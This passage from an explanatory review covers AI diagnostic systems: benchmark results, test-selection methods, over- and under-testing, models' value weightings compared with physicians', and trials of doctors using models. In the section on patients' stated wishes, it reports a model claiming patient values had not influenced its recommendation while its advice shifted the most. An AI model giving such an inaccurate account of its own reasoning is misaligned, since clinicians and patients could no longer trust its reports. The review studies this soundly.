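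The *Science* version partly answers the objection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians got 36% of the complex cases right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, against 83% for the orchestrator. Lack of references therefore explains only a small part of the gap. The small number of doctors is also less of a problem than it seems, since the original 21 made 764 diagnoses and the best of them got only 41% right. The absence of specialists is a stronger objection, because both versions compared the system with individual physicians, while a hospital would bring several specialists to a case this difficult.

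Case selection is a more serious problem for judging the balance between errors. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false positives. A system that always suspects a rare disease and keeps testing until it finds one would do well on these cases, but in family practice it would put many healthy people through needless tests. The newer version adds a set of more typical emergency department cases, on which the orchestrator scored 80% and physicians 47%. This suggests that its advantage isn't confined to rare conditions, but diagnostic accuracy on those cases still doesn't show how often it would produce false positives.

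A related difficulty is that the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result when someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention. At first it replied "Not Available", but this revealed which tests hadn't contributed to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

That review addresses leaks, but not whether the invented results are as misleading as real ones. The Gatekeeper makes its results fit the case, so they probably include few of the false positives that real tests produce. If each test gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people, a healthy person who has 20 unrelated tests has a 64% chance of at least one, which may lead to further tests. In the simulation, an unnecessary test mostly adds to the bill, so the study probably understates the harm of over-testing.

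Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the orchestrator and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

### Choosing tests by expected information

The orchestrator leaves the choice of tests to a discussion between simulated doctors. A more explicit method is to calculate how much each test is likely to reveal. ACTMED, which Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) developed in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, does this by using a language model to predict test results.

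The model first estimates the patient's probability of illness, *p*. For each available test, it then generates several results that this patient might plausibly get and estimates the new probability, *q*, after each one. The information in a result is

*q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is zero if the result leaves the probability unchanged, and it grows as *q* moves away from *p*. ACTMED averages it over the imagined results and recommends the test with the highest average. A clinician can review the recommendation before carrying out the test. The clinician then enters the real result, and the process repeats. The method can also divide the information by a measure of the test's cost, though the experiments treated all tests as equally expensive.

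Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tried ACTMED with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes, using data from about 1,000 patients in total. Each model could see at most three test results per patient. Both models were almost always right about kidney disease. For hepatitis C and diabetes, ACTMED was more accurate than letting the model pick the tests itself. Without ACTMED, the models chose almost the same tests for every diabetes patient.

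For hepatitis and diabetes, ACTMED even outperformed the same models when they had all the test results. Additional results can evidently distract a model, so over-testing can worsen diagnosis as well as add expense. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of ACTMED's choices and the resulting changes in risk to be reasonable. The method depends on a model that can predict test results well, which weaker models could not do.

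A rule for stopping early cut the number of tests by nearly half, with accuracy similar to or better than that of simpler ways of choosing tests. But the rule uses a decision threshold of 50%, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. At the middle of its three main settings, it calls for another test only if the test is expected to provide at least as much information as moving the patient's probability halfway to 50% would.

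For the man with chest pain, halfway from 10% to 50% is 30%, which corresponds to an information value of 0.15. The blood test has an expected value of only 0.10, so if it were the only test available, the model would stop and classify him too, even though the test is worth 0.62 units to him at 10:1. Replacing 50% with the 10:1 threshold of 9.1% would solve the problem in his case, because his risk is so close to that threshold that almost any informative test would qualify.

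Even with a better stopping rule, the most informative test may not be the most useful. In the earlier example, the second test's expected information is 0.24 after a positive first result and only 0.015 after a negative one. But at a cost ratio of 20:1, the test is worthless after the positive result and worth ordering after the negative one if it is cheap enough. Expected information measures how far a result would move the probability, while a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the threshold. A hospital could use expected information to shortlist tests and then apply its cost ratio to choose between them.

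### Settling on a diagnosis too early

Doctors call the list of illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms the *differential diagnosis*. Dropping alternatives from it too soon is called *premature closure*, and it can keep a doctor from ordering the right test. Rao and colleagues looked for premature closure in language models in *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026). They ran 21 models three times each on 29 vignettes that followed a patient through the stages of care.

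The models usually named the final diagnosis correctly but did much worse at listing the alternatives. Models built for reasoning did only slightly better than the others. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the study's main score is the area of a polygon that plots accuracy in five domains of clinical reasoning, so strength in one domain cannot fully hide weakness in another. Marc Succi, one of the researchers, warns in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) against assuming that "better final answers mean better clinical reasoning".

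A good final answer on a written case can hide premature closure, because the case may supply the decisive finding even if the model would not have looked for it. In a clinic, a doctor who has settled on heartburn may never order the blood test that would reveal a heart attack.

A model can stop testing too early because it weighs harms badly or because it estimates probabilities badly. Suppose it is 95% sure that a patient has heartburn. If muscle strain accounts for the other 5%, it can reasonably stop. If a heart attack accounts for 3 of those 5 percentage points, it should order the blood test, because the testing threshold in the earlier 10:1 example was 2.7%. A rule that stops at 95% confidence would treat both cases alike. The orchestrator's rule of diagnosing once certainty is high enough has the same weakness unless the panel also considers how dangerous the remaining possibilities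 are.

A model may also stop testing too early because it underestimates a danger, for example by putting a 3% risk of a heart attack at 0.1%. Rao and colleagues' result does not separate the two causes. A tester could tell them apart by asking the model, when it stops, how probable each dangerous alternative is.

Keeping every possible diagnosis open doesn't solve the problem, because each one may call for more tests. Maximin Lange and colleagues used a framework called BODHI to try to make models more willing to express doubt and ask for context. The rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question rose from less than 8% to 97%, and another model's rose from zero to about 74%. This is probably an improvement, since most such questions cost little, but the researchers have tried the framework only on vignettes. A similar readiness to order scans would be much more expensive.

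### Whether models order too many tests or too few

Doctors are an imperfect standard for how much to test. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 60% of diagnostic tests are unnecessary. In Microsoft's simulation, doctors and models that spent more on tests tended to be right more often, but the extra spending did not always help.

The clearest sign of over-testing is how much o3 spent on its own. The budgeted orchestrator used the same model and was slightly more accurate at less than a third of the cost, so about 70% of o3's spending bought no additional accuracy. The prompt may partly explain this, since it told the models to ask for "enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis" and did not mention cost, while the orchestrator had a role devoted to saving money. The comparison shows that o3 could be much more economical, but not how much it would have spent if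 its prompt had simply asked it to avoid waste.

Weaker models had the opposite problem. Nori and colleagues think they considered too few illnesses and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one. GPT-4o spent $2,745 per case and was right about half the time. The budgeted orchestrator was right more often and spent less, so GPT-4o's problem was partly that it ordered the wrong tests, which a larger budget alone would not have fixed.

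The studies described earlier also had mixed results. Models asked for too little in Fang and colleagues' consultations and in *CARE-Bench*, but often declined to decide in Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis tasks. The studies differed in what the models could ask for and in how, if at all, the prompts described the drawbacks of asking.

A hospital could check its own past cases for both over-testing and under-testing. Whenever the model orders a test, the hospital can give it each possible result in a separate conversation and compare the advice. If the advice is always the same, the test was unnecessary by the model's own standard. To check for under-testing, the hospital can take cases in which the model stopped early, add the result of a test the model didn't order, and see how often the advice changes.

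## Comparing a model's values with those of doctors and patients

A model can apply its relative weighting of diagnostic errors perfectly, ordering only the tests that could change its advice, even if its patient would reject that weighting. Someone has to decide how bad a missed heart attack is compared with an unnecessary evening in hospital, and the patient, the doctor, the insurer and the company that built the model may all decide differently.

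### Whose costs a recommendation reflects

Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 14-year-old boy who has always been rather short. His level peaks at 8 in a test of how much growth hormone his body releases. The cutoff for a normal result is 10 in the US and 7 in many other countries, so his result is low in the US but normal in those countries. He has no other known cause of short stature. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, for little or no extra height. His doctor may think the treatment isn't worthwhile, while the boy may feel that even a chance of 2 cm is worth the trouble.

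The team gave GPT-4 this case three times with the same facts, telling it to answer as the doctor, the insurance company and the boy's parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended treatment when answering as the doctor but gave a scientifically grounded rationale for refusing it when answering as the insurer.

A model also has leanings when the prompt names no perspective, and some of them come from its developer. Yu and colleagues note that only about 40 contractors supplied the human feedback for the early model InstructGPT. Insurers also have a strong interest in these leanings. Nobody looking at a single patient's case would notice a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorize care, but Harvard Magazine quotes Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher and one of Yu's co-authors, as saying that such a fall could redirect billions of dollars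 if it applied across a whole health system.

The best argument for using the patient's own weighting of the two errors is that the patient suffers most of the harm from either one, but other people bear some of it. Suppose the man with chest pain thinks a missed heart attack is 10 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital. His threshold is 9.1%, so with a 10% risk he should go. But if he is well, he will have occupied a bed that another patient needed. If the hospital counts that as one more unit of harm, a needless trip does 2 units of harm instead of 1, the ratio falls to 5:1, and the threshold rises to 16.7%, so he should stay at home.

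Neither calculation is mistaken. A reasonable compromise is to let patients judge the harms to themselves and have the health service add the harms to others under a published rule. Patients could then see why the advice differs from what they would have chosen. An insurer's costs could be added in the same way. This explanation is not available when a model combines all these interests in unknown proportions.

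### Inferring values from clinical dilemmas

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built ValuePrism, a set of 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, to find out what mixture of values current models have absorbed. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. In another, parents want intensive care to continue for a baby born at 25 weeks with severe bleeding in the brain, while several clinicians think the treatment has become disproportionate. GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas from published cases. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the answer depended more on medical evidence than on values.

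Each option has a label for each of four values from medical ethics: *autonomy* (respecting the patient's wishes), *beneficence* (acting in the patient's best interest), *nonmaleficence* (avoiding harm) and *justice* (treating people fairly). An option scores +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting option 2's score from option 1's gives a difference Δ for each value, and the team assumed that

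log-odds of choosing option 1 = (w_A × Δ_A) + (w_B × Δ_B) + (w_N × Δ_N) + (w_J × Δ_J).

The weights *w* are the numbers that best fit a decision-maker's choices across the 50 cases. Suppose option 1 promotes autonomy, option 2 promotes beneficence, and neither affects anything else. The log-odds of choosing option 1 are then w_A − w_B, so someone who usually picks option 1 in such cases will have a higher weight for autonomy than for beneficence. The team converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

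Twelve models answered every case ten times in January 2026, and 25 US physicians answered every case once. The table gives the shares for the physicians as a group and for seven of the models.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
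| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Converting the weights to shares magnifies small differences between them, so the shares of 6% and 44% exaggerate the gap in behaviour between GPT-5.2 and the pooled physicians. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy, but its fitted weights predict that it would choose the beneficence option only about 65% of the time in the simple case above, compared with 47% for the pooled physicians.

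### How far the models were from the physicians

Chandak and colleagues measured how far each model's profile was from the pooled physicians' profile, then compared this with how far each physician was from the other physicians. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of distances that covered 95% of the physicians. The other four were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, which all gave autonomy a share between 6% and 13%.

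A model can fairly easily fall within the physicians' range, because each physician's profile is based on only 50 decisions and chance variation widens the range. When the team used a statistical method that pulls such noisy profiles toward the group average, the range narrowed, and eight of the 12 models had at least an 88% probability of lying outside it. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were more likely to be inside than outside. Whether most models resemble physicians therefore depends on the method.

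A distance also doesn't show whether a model gives a value more or less weight than physicians do. The individual physicians' shares for autonomy ranged from 17% to 81%, with a median of 34%. All 12 models were below that median, and six were below all 25 physicians, even though the models differed from one another overall about as much as the physicians did.

The labels are the weakest part of the method. When eight physicians labelled the cases again without seeing the original labels, any two of them agreed only 59% of the time, even though they had helped to write or approve the cases. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a value at all. Switching to the new labels changed which value had the largest share for six of the 12 models, and changed the full order of the four values for ten.

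The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less, partly because the team kept the original label wherever the new labels had no majority, which was the case for more than a third of them. Still, the evidence that GPT-5.2 is unusually far from this panel is stronger than the evidence that it values beneficence above everything else.

A profile can also go out of date quickly. In July 2026 the team tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its share for autonomy was 12%, twice GPT-5.2's, and its distance from the physicians was just inside the range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

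ValuePrism's weights cannot be converted into a cost ratio, which applies when a patient may or may not be ill, because the dilemmas are about what to do when the patient's condition is largely known. A model that gives little weight to autonomy might be more likely to send a reluctant patient to hospital, but the study didn't test this.

### One model's values for every patient

When models answered the same case ten times, the typical model gave at least nine identical answers in 82% of cases. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option received more than 70% of their votes. The models were no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians.

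This does not show that a model is more rigid than a doctor, because each physician answered each case only once and might well have given the same answer ten times. But one model's answers can reach far more patients than one doctor's. A patient who dislikes a doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, and over a year the patients of a large hospital will encounter many different views. If the hospital, or a whole country, relies on one model, every patient encounters the same view, which Chandak and colleagues call a deployment monoculture.

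Asking several models and showing the doctor where they disagree might help, but it would cost more and take longer, and someone would have to choose which models to include. It might do little for autonomy, because none of these 12 models gave it as large a share as the median physician did.

Another safeguard would be a model that adapts to what each patient wants. Chandak and colleagues tested this indirectly by rewriting the sentences in each case that bear on the four values. Rewording them without changing their meaning altered the answer less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the case was rerun unchanged. Reversing their meaning, for example by saying that the patient preferred the other treatment, altered it 23% of the time. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the models respond to values and not just to wording. But about three-quarters of the answers stayed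 the same after the reversal. Some of them should have, since a patient's preference is only one consideration in a dilemma, and the study can't show how many.

### Earlier comparisons on glucose and triage

A narrower task avoids the disputed labels. *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) asked five commercial models to compare pairs of synthetic patients with type 1 diabetes, using summaries of glucose sensor readings. Low and high blood sugar are both harmful, so anyone who judges which patient has better control must decide how many hours of one are as bad as an hour of the other. The paper compared the models' rankings with the Glycemia Risk Index, a score based on clinicians' judgements of this trade-off.

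Newer models' rankings of the patients matched the index more closely than older models' rankings did. But when the researchers varied the profiles, they found cases where the models weighed mildly low and mildly high blood sugar differently from the clinicians. A good overall correlation can hide this kind of disagreement, because most pairs of patients differ enough that any sensible weighting would rank them in the same order.

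An older experiment shows how hard it is to align a model with even one doctor. In Kohane (2024), *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane decided which patient in each of 200 simulated pairs a clinic should see first. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced then chose from the same pairs. GPT-4o and Claude each scored 0.17 for agreement with him and Gemini scored 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the pairs marked as easy, agreement was only 0.22 to 0.34.

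Kohane next showed the models 100 of his decisions on other pairs as a guide. GPT-4o's agreement with him rose to 0.26, but Gemini's fell to 0.14 and Claude's to 0.05. The results varied so much between runs that these changes may be partly due to chance. No second doctor judged the pairs, so the low scores could reflect Kohane's own preferences as much as the models' faults. All three models are long out of date.

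After choosing between a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, all three models cited the principle of favouring the worst-off. GPT-4o and Claude applied it to the woman with cancer, whose illness could be cured or could spread, while Gemini applied it to the older patient. A hospital that asked only which principle each model follows would have missed this difference.

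### What models do with a patient's stated wishes

Models readily acknowledge a patient's preferences in their answers, and *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether their advice changes as well. It used two vignettes based on the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each vignette came with one of 12 statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or a note that the patient had stated no preference.

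GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek 3.0, and Claude and Gemini 2.0. All four models acknowledged the patient's values whenever a patient stated them, but the average rating moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points, which is between 13% (Gemini) and 27% (DeepSeek) of the maximum possible change of 4 points.

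The paper also gives the same shifts as "3% to 7% of the maximum possible shift", which contradicts its index. This is probably an arithmetic slip, since dividing the index by four a second time produces those figures. The larger range is correct.

These results have other limitations. Each model saw each combination of vignette and statement only once. The models rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked whether a recommendation that moved from 3 to 4 was in fact more aggressive. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so they could move at most one point toward caution. A small shift may also sometimes be the right response. Someone with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies may still need a heart tracing, and a patient who wants to make his own decisions has not asked for either more or less treatment.

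The direction of the shifts is more worrying than their size. For eight of the statements, Basu had specified in advance whether the advice should become more or less aggressive. DeepSeek's advice shifted in the specified direction every time, GPT-5.2's and Claude's 75% of the time, and Gemini's 62.5%. DeepSeek changed its ratings most, yet it was the only model that ever reported that the patient's values had not influenced its recommendation. This mismatch between reported influence and actual advice resembles the one between the cost ratios that models report and those implied by their decisions.

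Basu then tried six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the chest discomfort case. Making the model score each treatment against the patient's values, or disclose its own leanings before and after reading the preferences, raised the share of shifts in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four of the eight statements to five. Telling the model to list the patient's values before it reasoned made its advice slightly less responsive. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect, and two vignettes are too few to show which prompt works best. The experiment does give a good reason not to accept a model's claim that it has considered a patient's wishes as evidence that it has.

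### Letting each patient set the threshold

A service could ask patients how they weigh the two errors and convert the answer into a threshold, instead of relying on a model to infer their wishes from the conversation. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a proposal like this by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her colleagues. They object to diagnostic software that recommends follow-up when the probability of disease exceeds a threshold set by its programmers, often without showing the doctor the probability or the threshold. Instead, patients would fill in a short questionnaire before a scan. It might ask whether they would rather face complications from surgery on a harmless growth or have a cancer overlooked. The software would report the probability of disease, and the doctor would interpret it in light of the patient's answers.

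Comparing these values matters because a tool can estimate the risk correctly and still give bad advice if its values differ from the patient's. For example, two people each have an 8% risk of an emergency. One considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and the other considers it 5 times as bad. A tool with a fixed ratio of 10:1 would advise both to stay at home. By the first person's values, this is bad advice, because staying has an expected harm of 1.6 units and going only 0.92.

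Patients' values can also differ greatly from a tool's default. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* studied bowel scans using a discrete choice experiment, which infers how people weigh outcomes from their choices between alternatives. On average, patients and professionals would accept 2,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer, but only six to find one more polyp. These figures imply thresholds of about 0.04% and 14%. NICE's 3% threshold for urgent cancer referrals lies between them.

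Some people also distrust stated preferences because they can produce numbers like 2,250. A triage service that applied this number literally would send in anyone with a risk above 1 in 2,251, which in the earlier example means all 1,000 callers. People who choose between descriptions of a scan may not picture thousands of needless colonoscopies, or may not expect to have one. Their answers may also change with the wording, as in the standard gamble. Some patients have no settled view, so the service still needs a default for them. It could at least show patients what their answers imply, for instance "of 100 people like you whom we would send in, about 95 would turn out to be well", and let them reconsider.

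Workload is a more manageable problem. Eliciting values properly takes time, so researchers usually survey a sample of the population and apply the average to everyone. But a patient's values affect the advice only when their risk is near the threshold. Suppose a service expects nearly all its patients to have ratios between 5:1 and 20:1. In the earlier example with four risk groups, the choice of ratio within that range would change the advice only for the 200 people with a 10% risk, so the service would not need to ask the other 800. However, a patient who may be having a heart attack can't be expected to fill in a form, so an emergency service would have to ask in advance or use its default.

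Fairness is a harder problem, because following each patient's values can put poorer patients at a disadvantage. Suppose two men each have a 10% risk of a heart attack, and both think a missed heart attack is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary evening in hospital. One of them would also lose a night's wages, which makes a needless trip twice as bad for him and lowers his ratio to 5:1. A tool that uses these ratios would advise him to stay at home and the other man to go to hospital. Over thousands of patients, this would leave more heart attacks untreated among the poor, while very anxious patients would take up more of the beds.

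A service could limit both effects by setting two risk thresholds. It would urge everyone above the higher one to come in, send in nobody below the lower one, and let patients' values decide only between the two. It could also reduce the cost of coming in, for example by paying for transport. Neither measure solves the problem, because any limit that protects poorer patients also overrides what some of them want.

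Patients seem to want a doctor involved. According to Stanford HAI, patient groups at two US universities rejected arrangements that left the doctor out, including one in which the software used the patient's own values to set the threshold. A doctor can also catch answers that make no sense. For example, the article suggests a threshold of 90% for a patient who dreads treatment. By the formula, such a patient would have to consider a needless follow-up nine times as bad as a missed cancer, and a doctor should check whether the patient really thinks so before acting on the threshold.

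### Whether a model should match physicians at all

Most of these studies use physicians as the standard. This makes some sense, because physicians see the consequences of both kinds of error and answer for their decisions. An earlier version of the ValuePrism study, *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, concluded that some models "significantly underweight patient autonomy". The revised version reports the same kind of gap, but its abstract no longer calls it underweighting. The change is an improvement, because "underweight" implies that the physicians' weighting was correct.

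The physicians in the panel were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres in one country, and they disagreed widely with one another. Doctors' values also can't be assumed to match their patients'. Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment explain regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences do.

Even a hospital that wanted a model to match its doctors would have to choose between what they do and what they think they should do. Dutch family doctors miss acute coronary syndromes at an estimated rate of 0.5% to 5%, which is higher than most of those surveyed by Harskamp and colleagues said they would accept. A model trained on the doctors' decisions would therefore learn a higher miss rate than one trained on their survey answers.

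*What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* compared five ways of setting the level of blood clot risk at which hospital patients need preventive treatment. The resulting thresholds differed more than tenfold. One method used physicians' behaviour to infer a threshold of 0.55%, a ratio of about 180:1. But that behaviour depended on the software physicians used. Those who used a decision tool as directed gave preventive treatment to 48% of patients, compared with 76% when physicians did not use it. A model matched to doctors who follow such software would therefore partly reflect the software rather than the doctors' own judgement.

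For these reasons, a panel of physicians is more useful for flagging unusual models than for setting the ratio a model should match. If a model weighs the errors in a way that hardly any doctor would, the hospital should find out why before using it. A model within the doctors' range may still have the wrong ratio for the patients it will advise. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) proposes an international effort to record both the decisions clinicians make and the ones they think they ought to make, in many kinds of clinical setting. When asked at a 2025 conference whether ethical codes for medical AI would have to vary from place to place, Kohane said that developers can and should adjust models to local differences, according to Harvard Magazine. The project's data would help with that, though a clinic that rarely refers patients because it has no ambulance may not want a model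 to copy that pattern.

Some researchers want a model to reproduce the spread of doctors' opinions, so that if physicians split 55 to 45, so would its answers. That would restore variety, but two identical patients would then receive opposite advice by chance, without knowing it. It would be more useful to tell both patients that doctors disagree and what each option would mean for them. The models in the ValuePrism study could already do much of this. On average, their replies mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. But even when the prompt no longer required them to choose, they recommended one of the two options in about 99% of replies.

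## Testing the model together with the people who use it

Even if a model weighs the two errors exactly as its patients would want, the doctor or patient using it may follow its advice, ignore it or misread it. Patients' outcomes therefore depend on the operating point of the model and its user together. Tests of the model alone cannot measure this combined operating point, which can differ a good deal from the model's own.

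### How acceptance changes the miss rate

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. A model catches 90 of the heart attacks and gives false alarms for 180 of the 900 other patients. A doctor working alone catches 80 and gives 90 false alarms. If their errors are unrelated, the model catches 18 heart attacks that the doctor would miss, the doctor catches 8 that the model would miss, and both miss 2.

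Suppose the doctor sees the model's answer and, whenever the two disagree, accepts it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The doctor then still misses 3.6 (20%) of the 18 cases that only the model would catch, 6.4 (80%) of the 8 that only the doctor would catch, and the 2 that neither would catch. The joint miss rate is 12%, better than the doctor's 20% but worse than the model's 10%. The table compares this doctor with two others and gives the total loss with errors weighted 20:1.

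| Who decides | Heart attacks missed, of 100 | Needless admissions, of 900 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 20 | 90 | 490 |
| Model alone | 10 | 180 | 380 |
| Doctor who accepts 80% of the model's answers | 12 | 162 | 402 |
| Doctor who accepts 60% of its alarms and 90% of its reassurances | 16.4 | 122 | 450 |
| Doctor who accepts 65% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones | 11.1 | 100 | 322 |

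A doctor who accepts a fixed share of the model's answers always gets results between their own and the model's. A doctor who trusts the model's reassurances more than its alarms can undo much of its caution. In this example, the doctor and model together miss 64% more heart attacks than the model alone, even if the hospital chose the model because it suited a ratio of 20:1. Only the last doctor, who accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, has a lower total loss than the model alone.

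Those last rates are close to what Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answer and sources from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, and could then change their answers. Doctors switched to the system's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and in 35.4% of cases where they were right and it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors may behave differently in triage, where they have a patient in front of them and no list of options.

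### Trials of doctors with and without a model

The best-known early trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found that giving doctors GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources made almost no difference to their scores on written cases. GPT-4 on its own scored far higher than doctors with or without it, a result that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes as sobering for supporters of human–AI collaboration.

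Later randomized trials found clearer gains. Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the 2024 cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the doctor's and commented on both (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave doctors, most of them kidney specialists, GPT-5's suggestions on difficult kidney cases (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026).

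| Trial | Doctors | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The model alone scored highest in all three trials, though in Everett and colleagues' trial its lead over the assisted doctors could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues credit the doctors' gain to the way their system structured the exchange, since the cases and scoring were the same as in the 2024 trial. But their participants also had more practice with generative AI. Only 8% were new to it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The score "without the model" came from the first answers of doctors who later saw the model's analysis, so part of those doctors' improvement may come from a second look at the case.

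In the kidney trial, doctors made too little use of the model. In 178 responses the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor switched in only 85 of them (48%). Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This is probably weak evidence that doctors resist bad advice, because the 69 appear to be all the right first answers in the group. GPT-5 was probably right about most of those cases too, so the doctors would rarely have seen a wrong suggestion.

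Doctors also left good advice unused in an April 2026 trial, reported in a later version of *First, do NOHARM* by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025). In the trial, 101 US generalists wrote treatment plans for cases that other doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Access to GPT-5.4 raised their scores modestly. Those who used it exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average and often omitted its appropriate suggestions. Plans that added all its suggestions to the doctors' own would have scored higher than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 did. However, the scoring counted harm to patients but not expense, so it may favour plans that include everything.

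Training doctors to use a model might help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, found that doctors with a model scored 71.4% and doctors without one scored 42.6%. All 60 participants had taken a course on AI, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the training.

Doctors diagnose slightly better on average when they use a model. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies covering 498 doctors and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations. Their update, which includes 42 studies, found a gain of 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). With a gain of that size, an average doctor with a model would outscore about 59% of doctors without one, instead of 50%. The benefit varied widely between specialties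 and models, and most of the studies were preprints or used simulated cases, so the average is a poor guide to how much a particular tool would help in a busy clinic.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, has tested a tool called AI Consult on real patients. It checks what the clinician writes in the patient's record and raises an alert if something looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool in a study of 39,849 visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomized trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the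 difference could be due to chance.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded with the tool. It presents this as better decision-making, but the trial found no clear improvement in the prescribing of antibiotics or malaria drugs. When reviewers judge care from written notes, higher ratings may partly reflect better notes rather than better care.

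### When doctors accept wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. Qazi and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the uses and limits of AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

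The doctors who received advice with planted errors chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for those who received sound advice. If the errors had no effect on the three cases without them, accuracy in the three flawed cases was about 62%.

A hospital would soon stop using a model that erred in half of its cases, so we can't use the trial to predict how many patients automation bias would harm. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, though, because a doctor who has seen 50 good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one.

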